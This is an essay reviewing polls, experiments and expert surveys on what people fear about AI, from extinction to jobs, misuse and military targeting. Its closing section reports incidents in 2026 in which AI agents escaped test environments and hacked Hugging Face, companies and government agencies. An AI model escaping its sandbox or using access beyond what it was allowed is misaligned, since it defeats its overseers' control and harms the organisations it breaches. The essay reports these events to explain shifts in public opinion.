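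Coverage became darker after ChatGPT. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) describes a more cautious and even alarmist tone, with a larger share of sentences about danger presenting AI as its source rather than as a solution. The amount of coverage also grew enormously, so almost any topic connected with AI got more space. In Sweden, according to *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), articles about short-term risks multiplied far more than articles about long-term ones from January 2023, and most articles contained no main argument about risk. The faster growth in articles about short-term risks is the opposite of what would be expected if extinction stories had been pushing out stories about present harm.

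### The distraction hypothesis

The distraction hypothesis starts from the observation that attention is limited. Psychologists who study climate change describe a "finite pool of worry," in which growing concern about one danger leaves less for others. The AI researcher Blake Richards and three colleagues applied similar reasoning to AI in the magazine *Noema* in July 2023. They wrote that people and institutions can attend to only so much, and that people copy each other in choosing what to attend to, so a whole society can end up focused on one thing.

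On this view, the extinction story attracts attention because it is dramatic and familiar from films, while present harms, such as a biased program turning down loan applicants, are often dull. If extinction gets most of the attention, people denied loans, or women whose faces appear in deepfake pornography, have less chance of getting a law that helps them. Critics such as Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, who wrote in *Scientific American* in 2023, added that this suits the technology companies, because a speculative future danger troubles them less than a regulator's questions about the products they sell today. Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, argued that money and lawmakers' time go to the dangers that cause the most alarm.

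Institutions also took up the argument. A June 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, concluded that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The UK House of Lords later called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The nearer dangers the Lords had in mind were cyberattacks, child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation, all of which are forms of misuse.

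The two sides of this dispute differ mostly over how soon the harm will come and how certain it is. Their disagreement doesn't quite match the contrast between misuse and autonomous machines, because the present harms that critics cite include side effects, such as biased decisions and lost jobs, along with misuse, and extinction could come through misuse too.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes the opposing view, that worries about AI tend to rise and fall together. Someone who reads that AI might kill everybody may also become more suspicious of the company's hiring software. Or the extra worry might displace concern about something unrelated, such as asteroids. Both accounts are plausible, and for most of 2023 people on both sides asserted theirs without evidence. But the accounts predict different results. If worries about AI share a fixed pool of concern,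 people who have just read about extinction should rate present harms as less serious than other people do.

### Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested that prediction in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They preregistered their hypotheses and methods, then ran three online experiments with 10,800 people from Prolific, balanced for gender and political ideology. The first, in February 2024, included 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, included 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, included 4,800 Americans. Nobody could take part twice.

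In each experiment, a computer randomly assigned people to one of four groups. One group read five news headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about AI as a catastrophic threat to humanity. Another read five about AI's immediate harms, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts would differ in subject but not in writing quality.

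Everyone then rated statements about existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. There were three kinds of rating:

- capability, or how likely AI was to cause the problem or be able to cause it;
- likelihood, or how probable the outcome was within ten years;
- impact, or how significant the outcome would be if it happened.

The first experiment used only the capability question. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that the question might mix up likelihood and impact, so they asked about each separately in the second experiment and used all three questions in the third.

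Reading the catastrophe headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. The table gives the differences between these readers and the control group. The P-values in the last column are the probabilities of getting a difference at least that large by chance if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi corrected them for the 69 hypotheses they tested, because testing more hypotheses makes it more likely that at least one will produce a positive result by chance.

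| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change after catastrophe headlines | Corrected P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
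| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven effects on immediate harms are positive, though only one of those is clearly distinguishable from chance. The seventh is a fall of 0.42 in how significant people in the second experiment thought immediate harms would be. The distraction hypothesis predicts such a fall, and the corrected P-value of 0.051 is just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. This result is a fair reason for doubt about the claim in the paper's title.

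The third experiment reduces the doubt. It was larger, each person rated all the statements rather than one of each kind, and the estimated effect on impact was slightly positive. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the true effect between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4 on the ten-point scale. A small distraction effect is still possible, but a fall as large as the one in the second experiment looks unlikely.

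None of the effects is large. A rise of 0.28 on a scale from 1 to 5 is about what you would get if a quarter of the group moved up one point and nobody else changed. By 2024 most participants had presumably already heard the idea that AI could end the world, which would limit the effect of five more headlines.

### Which harms people thought more serious

In the third experiment, people in all four groups, including the one that had just read about catastrophe, rated existential risks well below immediate harms on both capability and likelihood. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes people as much more worried about present risks and quotes Gilardi as saying that public discussion shouldn't be "either-or".

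Hoes and Gilardi measured what people expected, not how worried they were. Nearly everyone should think biased software far more likely than extinction, since it already exists, but they can still be very worried about extinction. Oddly, people rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate harms, although human extinction is obviously worse than biased software. They may have given high ratings to anything that sounded bad, as people often do on rating scales, or read "significant" as "relevant to me". Zhang and Dafoe's respondents had likewise rated catastrophic system failures as slightly less important than smaller problems.

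The experiments don't show how fear of misuse compares with fear of autonomous machines, either. Hoes and Gilardi's category of immediate harms combines misinformation, which people often spread deliberately, with bias and job loss, which are usually unintended. Their existential risks are the closest match to autonomous-machine fear, since the scenario behind them is AI escaping human control. But the two sets of ratings could differ because of when the harms occur as easily as because of who causes them.

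### Space in newspapers, money and lawmakers' time

Having people read five headlines once is a good test of whether thinking about extinction immediately makes them care less about present harms. It is a poor test of what Buolamwini and others were complaining about, because people answering a questionnaire can rate every danger highly. Newspaper editors, foundations and parliamentary committees have limited space, money and time, so they have to choose which dangers to prioritize.

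An experiment that takes a few minutes and uses one reading would also miss the effects of months of repetition. If extinction stories led the news every week for a year, people might slowly come to think of AI as a problem for the future. Polls help a little, since daily worry and concern about extinction both stayed fairly flat through 2023, but they don't track concern about present harms over the same months in enough detail to settle the question.

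Rankings would come closer to testing whether people have a limited pool of concern, because ranking one danger higher means ranking another lower. Hoes and Gilardi had people rank outcomes in their first two experiments, but their test of the distraction hypothesis uses the ratings.

The evidence about institutions is patchy, and most of it doesn't favour the critics. The press counts suggest extinction took up a small share of fast-growing coverage. In October 2023, five months after the CAIS statement, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. The Ford Foundation, a large funder of work on present harms, gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, after a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. In the critics' favour, three of the four roundtables on risk at Britain's AI safety summit in November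 2023 dealt with dangers connected to extinction, and one dealt with harm to democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said other international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle present harms.

No one can know what the order, the grant or the summit would have looked like without the warnings. The executive order might have been stricter about bias, or there might have been no order at all, if alarm about extinction was what put AI on the agenda. Neither headline experiments nor a list of what governments did can show which would have happened.

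### Messages that make people act

Campaigners, unlike pollsters, want to know what would make someone sign a petition. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied this in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveying 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by contacting their representative.

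This method, called maximum difference scaling, is a repeated forced choice. Each person saw each message about three times on average, always alongside different ones, so the researchers could rank the messages and estimate the distances between them.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Weapons of mass destruction came third, with a modest score. People more often picked messages from the other three themes as the least persuasive, and existential risk came last. It ranked last or second-last in most population groups, and its highest rank was fourth of six, among people aged 18 to 24.

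Trippenbach and colleagues also note that around 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI. The two findings are compatible because the polls asked for a rating and the message test asked for a choice. The researchers attribute the weakness of extinction messages partly to a reluctance to think about death, though they say they haven't tested this for AI.

The test provides less evidence about misuse than it might have, because no theme covered scams, deepfakes or surveillance. The closest theme, weapons of mass destruction, did better than existential risk. This suggests, but only weakly, that people respond more to human malice than to runaway machines, since a message about AI and nuclear weapons could make someone fear either. The wording of individual messages also mattered. One odd message, in which somebody found AI a good therapist until it made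 them doubt what was real, lowered the score of the whole mental health theme, which would otherwise have been picked as a favourite about as often as it was rejected.

To protect people from catastrophic risk, Trippenbach and colleagues advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children. They argue that laws requiring companies to test their systems, allow independent audits and pay for damage would help against both present and catastrophic dangers. They admit that this might not work, because a campaign about chatbots and children could end with only an age limit. Concern about a present harm would then have distracted from the future one, the reverse of the distraction hypothesis.

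Google searches followed a similar pattern to the message test. Searches for "AI extinction" rose from a very low base to a peak when CAIS published its statement in May 2023, and the British summit hardly affected them. Searches for "AI suicide" rose much more sharply in August 2025, after news reports about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had died by suicide, and searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time. People may search for a term out of curiosity as much as concern, so these figures show little beyond what caught their attention.

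### An evening at Harvard

Five headlines give readers only limited exposure to the extinction argument. An audience at Harvard University heard it at greater length on 11 March 2026, when Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions.

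Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report surveys of the audience taken before and after the event. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys. They chose among seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that companies developed it more or less unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range before the event to the 60–80% range afterwards.

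Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer twice, 29 gave a higher one and six a lower one. The average, counting each range as its midpoint, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose further, by 20 points, only because the middle answer crossed from one range to the next.

Newcomers changed the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the argument before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. They also became more confident in their answers. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have benefited more from the counterarguments, but two people are too few to support any explanation.

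Soares's audience was very different from the general public. People who attend a talk on why everyone will die are probably already interested in the idea. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed with the CAIS statement, compared with 70% of American voters in a July 2023 YouGov poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% in answer to a similar question, which did not ask them to assume that companies would go unimpeded.

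The survey had no comparison group, and the speaker was one of the two people running it. Some of the audience may have felt that a higher number was the polite answer, even on an anonymous form. The survey ended that night, so the newcomers could have returned to their old estimates within a week. Kestin and Soares did not ask about scams, bias or jobs, so it is unclear whether people who left more afraid of extinction cared less about those problems.

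## What people named as their main worry, August 2025 to July 2026

Between August 2025 and July 2026, some pollsters asked Americans to describe their AI worries in their own words, some gave them 16 or 20 harms to rate, and some asked which political issues mattered most to them. Misuse ranked ahead of autonomous machines in every survey of the public that covered both fears, but people often worried most about something else, such as losing jobs, trusting wrong answers or forgetting how to think.

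### In their own words

Civiqs, a US polling company, asks members of its online panel about AI every day. By late August 2025, 65% of American voters did not trust AI to be safe and 19% did. The company also asked people in what ways they thought AI was unsafe, and its *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) sorts the 4,565 typed answers into 11 categories. Software sorted the answers first, and staff reviewed the results. Each person counts once, under the worry they expressed most strongly. Civiqs left out the few who thought AI was safe or weren't sure.

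| Reason for calling AI unsafe | Share | Nearest kind of fear |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation, mistakes and false output | 21% | Side effect (malfunction), mostly |
| Malicious use by bad actors | 14% | Misuse |
| Lack of control and regulation | 12% | Unclear |
| Dependence and loss of critical thinking | 11% | Side effect |
| Job loss and social or economic impact | 9% | Side effect |
| Deepfakes, impersonation and identity fraud | 8% | Misuse |
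| AI becoming autonomous ("Terminator scenario") | 8% | Autonomous machines |
| Privacy and data security | 7% | Misuse, mostly |
| Biased programming and output | 7% | Side effect or misuse |
| Environmental impact | 2% | Side effect |
| Education and cheating | 1% | Side effect |

Each person is counted only once, so the categories can be added together. Malicious use and deepfakes total 22%, and including privacy raises the total for misuse to 29%, compared with 8% for the Terminator scenario. The categories that are mostly side effects total 44%.

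The answers that Civiqs quotes under "Lack of control" (12%) are about companies chasing profit and the absence of regulators, not machines escaping human control. Adding that 12% to the Terminator group would more than double the apparent fear of autonomous machines. The top category is mostly about chatbots that confidently invent facts, but some people in it complained about how easily others could spread lies.

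The word "unsafe" probably lowered the figure for jobs, since someone whose main worry is unemployment may not think of it as a safety problem. People who did mention jobs sometimes blamed other people for the danger. One wrote "AI doesn't scare me", but said they were scared of capitalists who wanted to replace workers with it.

Many people in the Terminator group named the film or Skynet, the computer network in it that attacks humanity. Hardly any of Cave and colleagues' British respondents had done so when they described AI, perhaps because that question wasn't about danger. One member of the Terminator group thought AI might escape its makers' control in 10 to 15 years, while another thought it was already trying to throw off the limits humans had set.

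### Sixteen worries, rated one at a time

In October 2025 the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans to rate 16 possible concerns about AI from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). The concerns appeared one at a time in random order. Travis M. reports the results in *Study Report*.

Misinformation was the most common main worry, followed by scams and manipulation, and then authoritarian control, in which governments use AI to watch and punish people. All three are kinds of misuse. Job loss ranked fourth, the concentration of power in a few hands fifth, and armed drones that choose their own targets sixth. Gradually handing decisions over to AI ranked seventh, and superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, ranked thirteenth. Fear that AI might suffer came last by a wide margin.

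The gap between the top three and the bottom 12 is too large to be due to chance. The order in the middle is much less certain, because many neighbouring scores are closer together than their margins of error. Every concern except AI suffering averaged above 2 ("somewhat concerned"), so even superintelligence worried the typical participant to some degree.

Misinformation was the top worry in both this survey and the one by Civiqs, but it was mainly a side effect of AI in Civiqs' survey and mainly misuse in this one. Most of the people in Civiqs' top category were complaining about errors. Clearer Thinking's participants read a definition that mentioned deepfakes and swarms of bots posing as humans to undermine democracy, and half of them also read about Russian propaganda campaigns.

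The superintelligence item also combined the two fears. Half the participants read a longer description, which first mentioned the possibility that one person in control of such an AI could control the whole world, and then the question of whether anybody could control it at all.

Reading the longer descriptions raised concern by only 0.14 of a point on average, which could be chance. This result and the small effects in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that a few minutes of reading doesn't change most people's views on AI much.

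Each of the 16 worries was also positively correlated with all the others, with an average correlation of 0.48 (where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Someone very worried about scams was therefore more likely than average to be worried about superintelligence. This is weak evidence that AI worries are complements, because some people give high ratings to everything, and a correlation between people at one moment doesn't show what happens to a person's other worries when one of them grows.

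About 43% of participants were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, while 2.4% were more concerned about their own lives. The sample was small and came from a recruitment website, and three-quarters of participants claimed at least moderate knowledge of AI, so the exact figures matter less than the overall pattern.

### Anthropic's survey of 52,000 Americans

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude and so has a stake in the subject, paid for the largest survey of the period. YouGov interviewed 51,993 people aged 16 and over online between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Anthropic (2026) published its announcement the following June.

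Respondents saw a list of 20 possible harms, flagged each one that personally concerned them, and rated how worried they were on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted everyone who was at least "somewhat worried". (It asked people to choose their top three *hopes* for AI, but not their top three fears, so the two sets of percentages aren't comparable.)

Only three harms worried a majority. Job loss worried 64%, cognitive dependency (people losing the ability to think for themselves) 56%, and misinformation 52%. Job loss was the most common worry in every state and among both Democrats (67%) and Republicans (62%).

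Criminal use, surveillance and terrorism worried more people than AI "going rogue" did. According to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent*, a rogue AI that destroys civilisation came last, at 27%.

The contrast with job loss is striking, but part of it comes from how the items were worded. The rogue AI item described the most extreme outcome, the end of civilisation, while "criminal use" can mean anything from a fake invoice upwards. People may have doubted a disaster on that scale as much as they doubted that a machine could act on its own. The flagging step probably lowered the rogue AI figure too, because it counted only worries that people felt personally concerned about. YouGov's plainer question about AI ending the human race had found 43% concerned that June.

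Anthropic had a stake in the results, and its announcement also promoted the company's own policy proposals. But YouGov did the interviewing, and Anthropic published at least one unfavorable finding, that only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about the technology. Misuse also ranked ahead of autonomous machines in surveys Anthropic wasn't involved in.

| Source | What people had to do | Top worry | Where autonomous machines came |
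|---|---|---|---|
| Civiqs, to August 2025 | Explain in their own words why AI is unsafe | Mistakes and false output (21%) | Joint sixth of 11 (8%) |
| Travis M., October 2025 | Rate 16 concerns | Misinformation, including deepfakes | Ceding control 7th and superintelligence 13th of 16 |
| Anthropic, November to December 2025 | Flag and rate 20 harms | Job loss (64%) | Rogue AI last of 20 (27%) |

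The leading worry varied with the question format and the worries listed. The share worried about autonomous machines was 8% when people had to think of it themselves and 27% when they saw it on a list. Unlike Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, none of the three surveys made people choose between the two fears.

### Jobs and thinking

In Anthropic's data, people with postgraduate degrees were nearly ten points more worried about job loss than people with no more than a high-school education. In Monmouth's 2015 poll, graduates were much less worried about extinction than non-graduates. The surveys are ten years apart, but the reversal is plausible. Graduates often do the kind of office work that AI now does well, so they can see it as a threat without fearing extinction.

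People who used AI at work every day were less worried about job loss than people who never used it (54% compared with 70%). As with Lee's office workers in the 1960s, it isn't clear whether familiarity reassured them or whether less worried people were more likely to start using AI.

The fear of losing the ability to think seems to be largely about other people. About one in five of those worried about dependency said they would feel significant disruption if AI disappeared the next day, compared with about a third of those who weren't worried. Anthropic calls the fear anticipatory, which may be right, though teachers were among the occupations most worried about it and had probably already seen the problem in their students.

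People also expressed more fear for jobs in general than for their own. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University telephone poll of 1,397 adults, 70% thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% in April 2025. Only 30% of employed respondents were concerned that AI would make their own job obsolete, up from 21%.

The poll also found concern about a newer side effect of AI, the burden of running it. People opposed an AI data centre in their own community by 65% to 24%. When interviewers read opponents three possible reasons, 72% cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use. Few people had raised the environment when Civiqs asked an open question the summer before. The difference may be partly due to the poll's list of reasons and partly due to the word "unsafe", since a higher electricity bill is not obviously a danger.

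### Likely extinction and a low priority

The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not put AI among their top two issues.

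"Don't care" is too strong, since voters could choose only two issues. Gallup's open-ended question that July produced an even lower figure. AI was a low priority, but it was not popular. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* found that 42% of Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade, 17% expected a positive one, and 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate it.

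In The Argument's figures, 27% of respondents thought extinction likely, and 25% thought so but did not rank AI among their top issues. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and did rank AI, which is about a third of the 6% who ranked it (with rounding, anything from a quarter to nearly a half). Most of the people who ranked AI therefore seem to have been worried mainly about something else, quite possibly jobs.

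Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, thinks the danger remains theoretical for voters until they see AI affect their own lives. This fits another result from the poll, in which voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which already had the most contact with AI. Jain compared this with abortion. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but they didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until it happened. On this view, the 27% measures how many people could quickly start to care. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis to make them care.

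### The Chapman fear survey

Chapman University in California has run a national survey of fears in most years since the mid-2010s. It gives people a long list of fears (85 in 2024) and reports the share who are afraid or very afraid of each. The list includes AI alongside ghosts, sharks, bankruptcy and war, so the results show how fears about technology compare with other fears.

Technology ranked high among people's fears from the start. Brookings' *Terrifying technology tops list of American fears* describes an early wave in which the leading fears included the theft of personal data and how companies and the government would use the data they collected. Robots and artificial intelligence were also grouped under technology, but a robot might act by itself, whereas people carry out cyberterrorism and tracking with computers.

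Two analyses of Chapman's data from 2017 looked at the fear of robots more closely. One, covering 1,541 people, used latent class analysis, which groups people by the pattern of their answers, so researchers don't have to set a cutoff for fear in advance. About 26% fell into a group with heightened fear of autonomous robots and AI. The researchers also examined how this fear was related to fears of loneliness, drones and unemployment.

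The other analysis, described in Baylor University's *People Afraid of Robots Are Much More Likely to Fear Losing Their* (2017), found that more than a third of Americans were "technophobes". Its definition was broader, covering fear of new technology that people don't understand as well as fear of robots and AI, which may explain the larger share. Technophobes were much more likely than other people to fear losing their jobs to technology. So in the same data, people who appeared to fear autonomous machines often had a side-effect fear too, and may have feared robots mainly as a threat to their jobs.

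Comparing percentages from different years requires caution because Americans became more afraid of nearly everything. Chapman University's *Chapman Survey of American Fears 2024* (2024) reports that only one fear passed 50% in 2015, and that all of the top ten did by 2018. A rise in fear of AI over that decade would mean little unless it outpaced the rise in other fears.

By the middle of the 2020s the list mentioned AI mainly in connection with work. Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 10* (2024) has 46.8% afraid of AI replacing people in the workforce, and Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025) has 49.2%. Several misuse fears that don't mention AI were ahead of it in 2025:

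- cyberterrorism, at 55.9%;
- government tracking of personal data, at 52.7%;
- corporate tracking of personal data, at 50.7%.

More people feared AI replacing workers than feared being unemployed themselves, but the gap was closing quickly as the share who feared their own unemployment rose from 30.1% in 2024 to 44.6% in 2025.

AI entered the top ten fears for the first time in Chapman's 2026 survey, conducted that spring. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* reports that "AI harming the political process" ranked third, behind corrupt government officials and another world war, and AI hurting the economy ranked seventh. AI harming the environment ranked somewhere below 18th, and AI replacing workers and AI harming personal relationships were both in the top 25. Cyberterrorism had fallen below the two highest-ranked AI fears.

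The AI items about politics and the economy look new, since in 2025 the only fear Chapman listed under "artificial intelligence" was about jobs. Americans had ranked corrupt officials first year after year and were already afraid of financial collapse, so an item that linked AI to either subject had a good chance of ranking high the first time it was included. The high rankings are therefore weak evidence of a sudden surge in fear of AI, though there may have been one.

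"AI harming the political process" is also hard to classify. A respondent may have meant a campaign faking a video of its opponent, which is misuse, or chatbots giving voters wrong information, which is a side effect. Probably few meant a machine trying to rig an election on its own. The wording blames AI itself, a habit that Turkle complained about in 1980.

### Machines that choose targets

In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, people opposed the military using AI to select targets, 51% to 36%. They were about evenly divided on the military using it for surveillance for security purposes, with 45% in favour and 44% against.

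Part of the opposition to AI target selection was probably to the people in charge. Republicans supported it 56% to 27%, and Democrats opposed it 72% to 20%. The parties were much closer on AI in general, with 78% of Republicans and 89% of Democrats at least somewhat concerned about it. If people had objected only to the machine, the gap on target selection should have been about as small. A Republican was president, so Democrats may have distrusted whoever would be using the weapon, and they may also be warier of military force of any kind.

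Views also differed by age. Among people born from 1997 to 2008, 69% opposed AI target selection and 24% supported it, while in the oldest group, born before 1946, 32% opposed it and 47% supported it. Younger people were also the most opposed to using AI for military surveillance.

The two questions differ both in whether the machine's task involves killing and in how big a role the machine has, and selecting targets ranks higher on both. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) separated these two factors. In January 2026 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people for the study in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 to 7.

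| How much the AI does | Not directly lethal | Lethal |
|---|---|---|
| Supports human decisions | Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | Identifies potential targets for future air strikes |
| Works with a human who decides | Recommends safe evacuation routes | Suggests attack options during combat |
| Acts without a human | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detects and destroys enemy units |

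In all nine countries, people rated the non-lethal uses as more appropriate than the lethal ones. Among the lethal uses, support fell as the AI took over more of the decision, and the system that destroys enemy units by itself was the least popular of the six uses in every country. Removing the human from the decision reduced support more when the AI was killing people than when it was jamming radios. This is decent evidence that autonomy itself bothers people, and bothers them most when lives are at stake.

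But the autonomous system's average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. The item described a defensive system on a battlefield, which is about the most acceptable kind of autonomous weapon. A drone that hunted people in a city would surely have scored lower.

These results look more favourable than Quinnipiac's, probably largely because of the wording. An AI that "identifies potential targets" leaves someone else to choose among them, while one that "selects" targets may make that choice itself. Reports that the US had used AI to choose targets in its 2026 air strikes on Iran, and reports of civilian casualties, may also have affected the American answers.

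Jungherr and colleagues found that people who thought AI would benefit society were much more supportive of military AI, as were those who favoured the use of military force. Believing that machines should never make life-and-death decisions made little difference to support for the six uses taken together. It did go with lower support for the fully autonomous weapon, so people's objections to killer robots don't extend to an army using AI to plan an evacuation.

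To the researchers' surprise, people who saw more risk in AI, including job loss, voter manipulation, loss of control over their lives and threats to humanity's existence, were slightly more supportive of military uses, after accounting for their other attitudes. Some may have reasoned that their own side should have AI if it is that powerful. Others may just think AI is important in every respect, good and bad. The survey can't separate these explanations.

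### AI researchers and risk experts

If the public's ranking reflects ignorance of how AI works, people who build it should rank things differently. In June and July 2024, a team at University College London emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers and used 4,260 completed surveys. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results.

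The survey included an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 researchers answered. The team sorted the answers by hand, assigning each to up to three categories. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk was at 3.4%. One researcher, in an answer under malicious use, dismissed the idea of a rogue superintelligence and worried instead about criminals, armies and greedy companies using much stupider software.

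O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to the emphasis on extinction, and extinction was indeed not the typical researcher's first worry. But the 3% understates fear of autonomous machines, because they split that fear among several categories. "Alignment and control" got another 4.0%, "advanced AI" 2.0% and "disempowerment" 1.0%. If no answer appears twice, the four categories total about 10%, almost as much as malicious use alone. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, made a similar point in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, writing that the 3% figure is incomplete because a larger group worried about controlling future AI.

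The misuse figures are also hard to interpret. "Misuse" meant incorrect or inappropriate use, which could include a doctor trusting a chatbot too much, but the example given was a powerful tool "in the wrong hands". Karanam found that few researchers said who would misuse AI or how. Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, and only some of those expressed a fear of bad people.

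Among researchers who thought artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across nearly all tasks) was inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. They answered in the summer of 2024, and AI agents have become far more capable since then, so their worries may have changed.

The researchers largely agreed with the British public when choosing from a list of possible harms. Both groups put disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime in their top three, though the British figures come from a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey. The groups disagreed more about whether AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Among the researchers, 9% thought they did, compared with 28% of the public.

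*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 by the Delphi method, in which participants answer in several rounds and can revise their ratings after seeing one another's reasons. Asked which three of 24 risks from the AI Risk Repository concerned them most over the next five years, 26.8% of the experts included weapons and cyberattacks. The next most common choices were concentration of power (23.5%), disinformation (22.1%), and "dangerous capabilities" and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6% each).

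Weapons and cyberattacks lost their lead in the severity ratings, which came only from experts on each risk. They tied with dangerous capabilities and with reckless competition between AI developers, at 3.49 out of 5. In a footnote, Saeri and colleagues say that a harm belongs under weapons and cyberattacks if it requires a person to use AI as a weapon. Dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or at copying itself, could cause mass harm through misuse, through an AI with the wrong goals, or by accident.

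Experts also estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody did anything new to prevent it. Catastrophe was defined broadly enough to include $100 billion in financial losses or a million deaths. The average estimates were about the same for dangerous capabilities (21.5%) and for weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%). The average was about 17% for AI misalignment, the risk closest to fear of autonomous machines. On these ratings, experts saw misuse and machines with the wrong goals as roughly similar dangers, while the public saw a much larger gap between them.

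The experts differed from the public most over jobs. Inequality and unemployment were not among their five most common concerns, although the experts gave them an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe even if governments and companies took sensible precautions.

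## Polls after the escaped-agent incidents, August to November 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Anthropic also disclosed that its agents had left test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. Pointer (2026) reported in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* that by October, agents from major technology companies had breached the websites of private companies, research institutions and several government agencies.

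None of the incidents came close to a machine takeover, but they changed what people could have in mind when a pollster asked about AI acting on its own. People could now read about such a machine in the news, whereas a year earlier they had to imagine one or remember one from a film.

In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused the company of "gambling with our lives" (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a long essay asking the leading American companies to slow down together, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea. OpenAI cancelled a model release planned for October because of safety concerns. President Trump called the warnings a hoax.

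Between 13 September and 13 October, pollsters ran at least eight national surveys about AI in the United States. In one of them, 69% of respondents said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Because the warnings came so soon after the incidents, the surveys can't separate the effect of one from the effect of the other. They also stop three weeks before the midterm elections of 3 November, so they don't cover opinion in that month. (Chapman University published its latest fear survey in October too, but Marketplace notes that the interviews took place in the spring.)

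### How many people thought AI might destroy humanity

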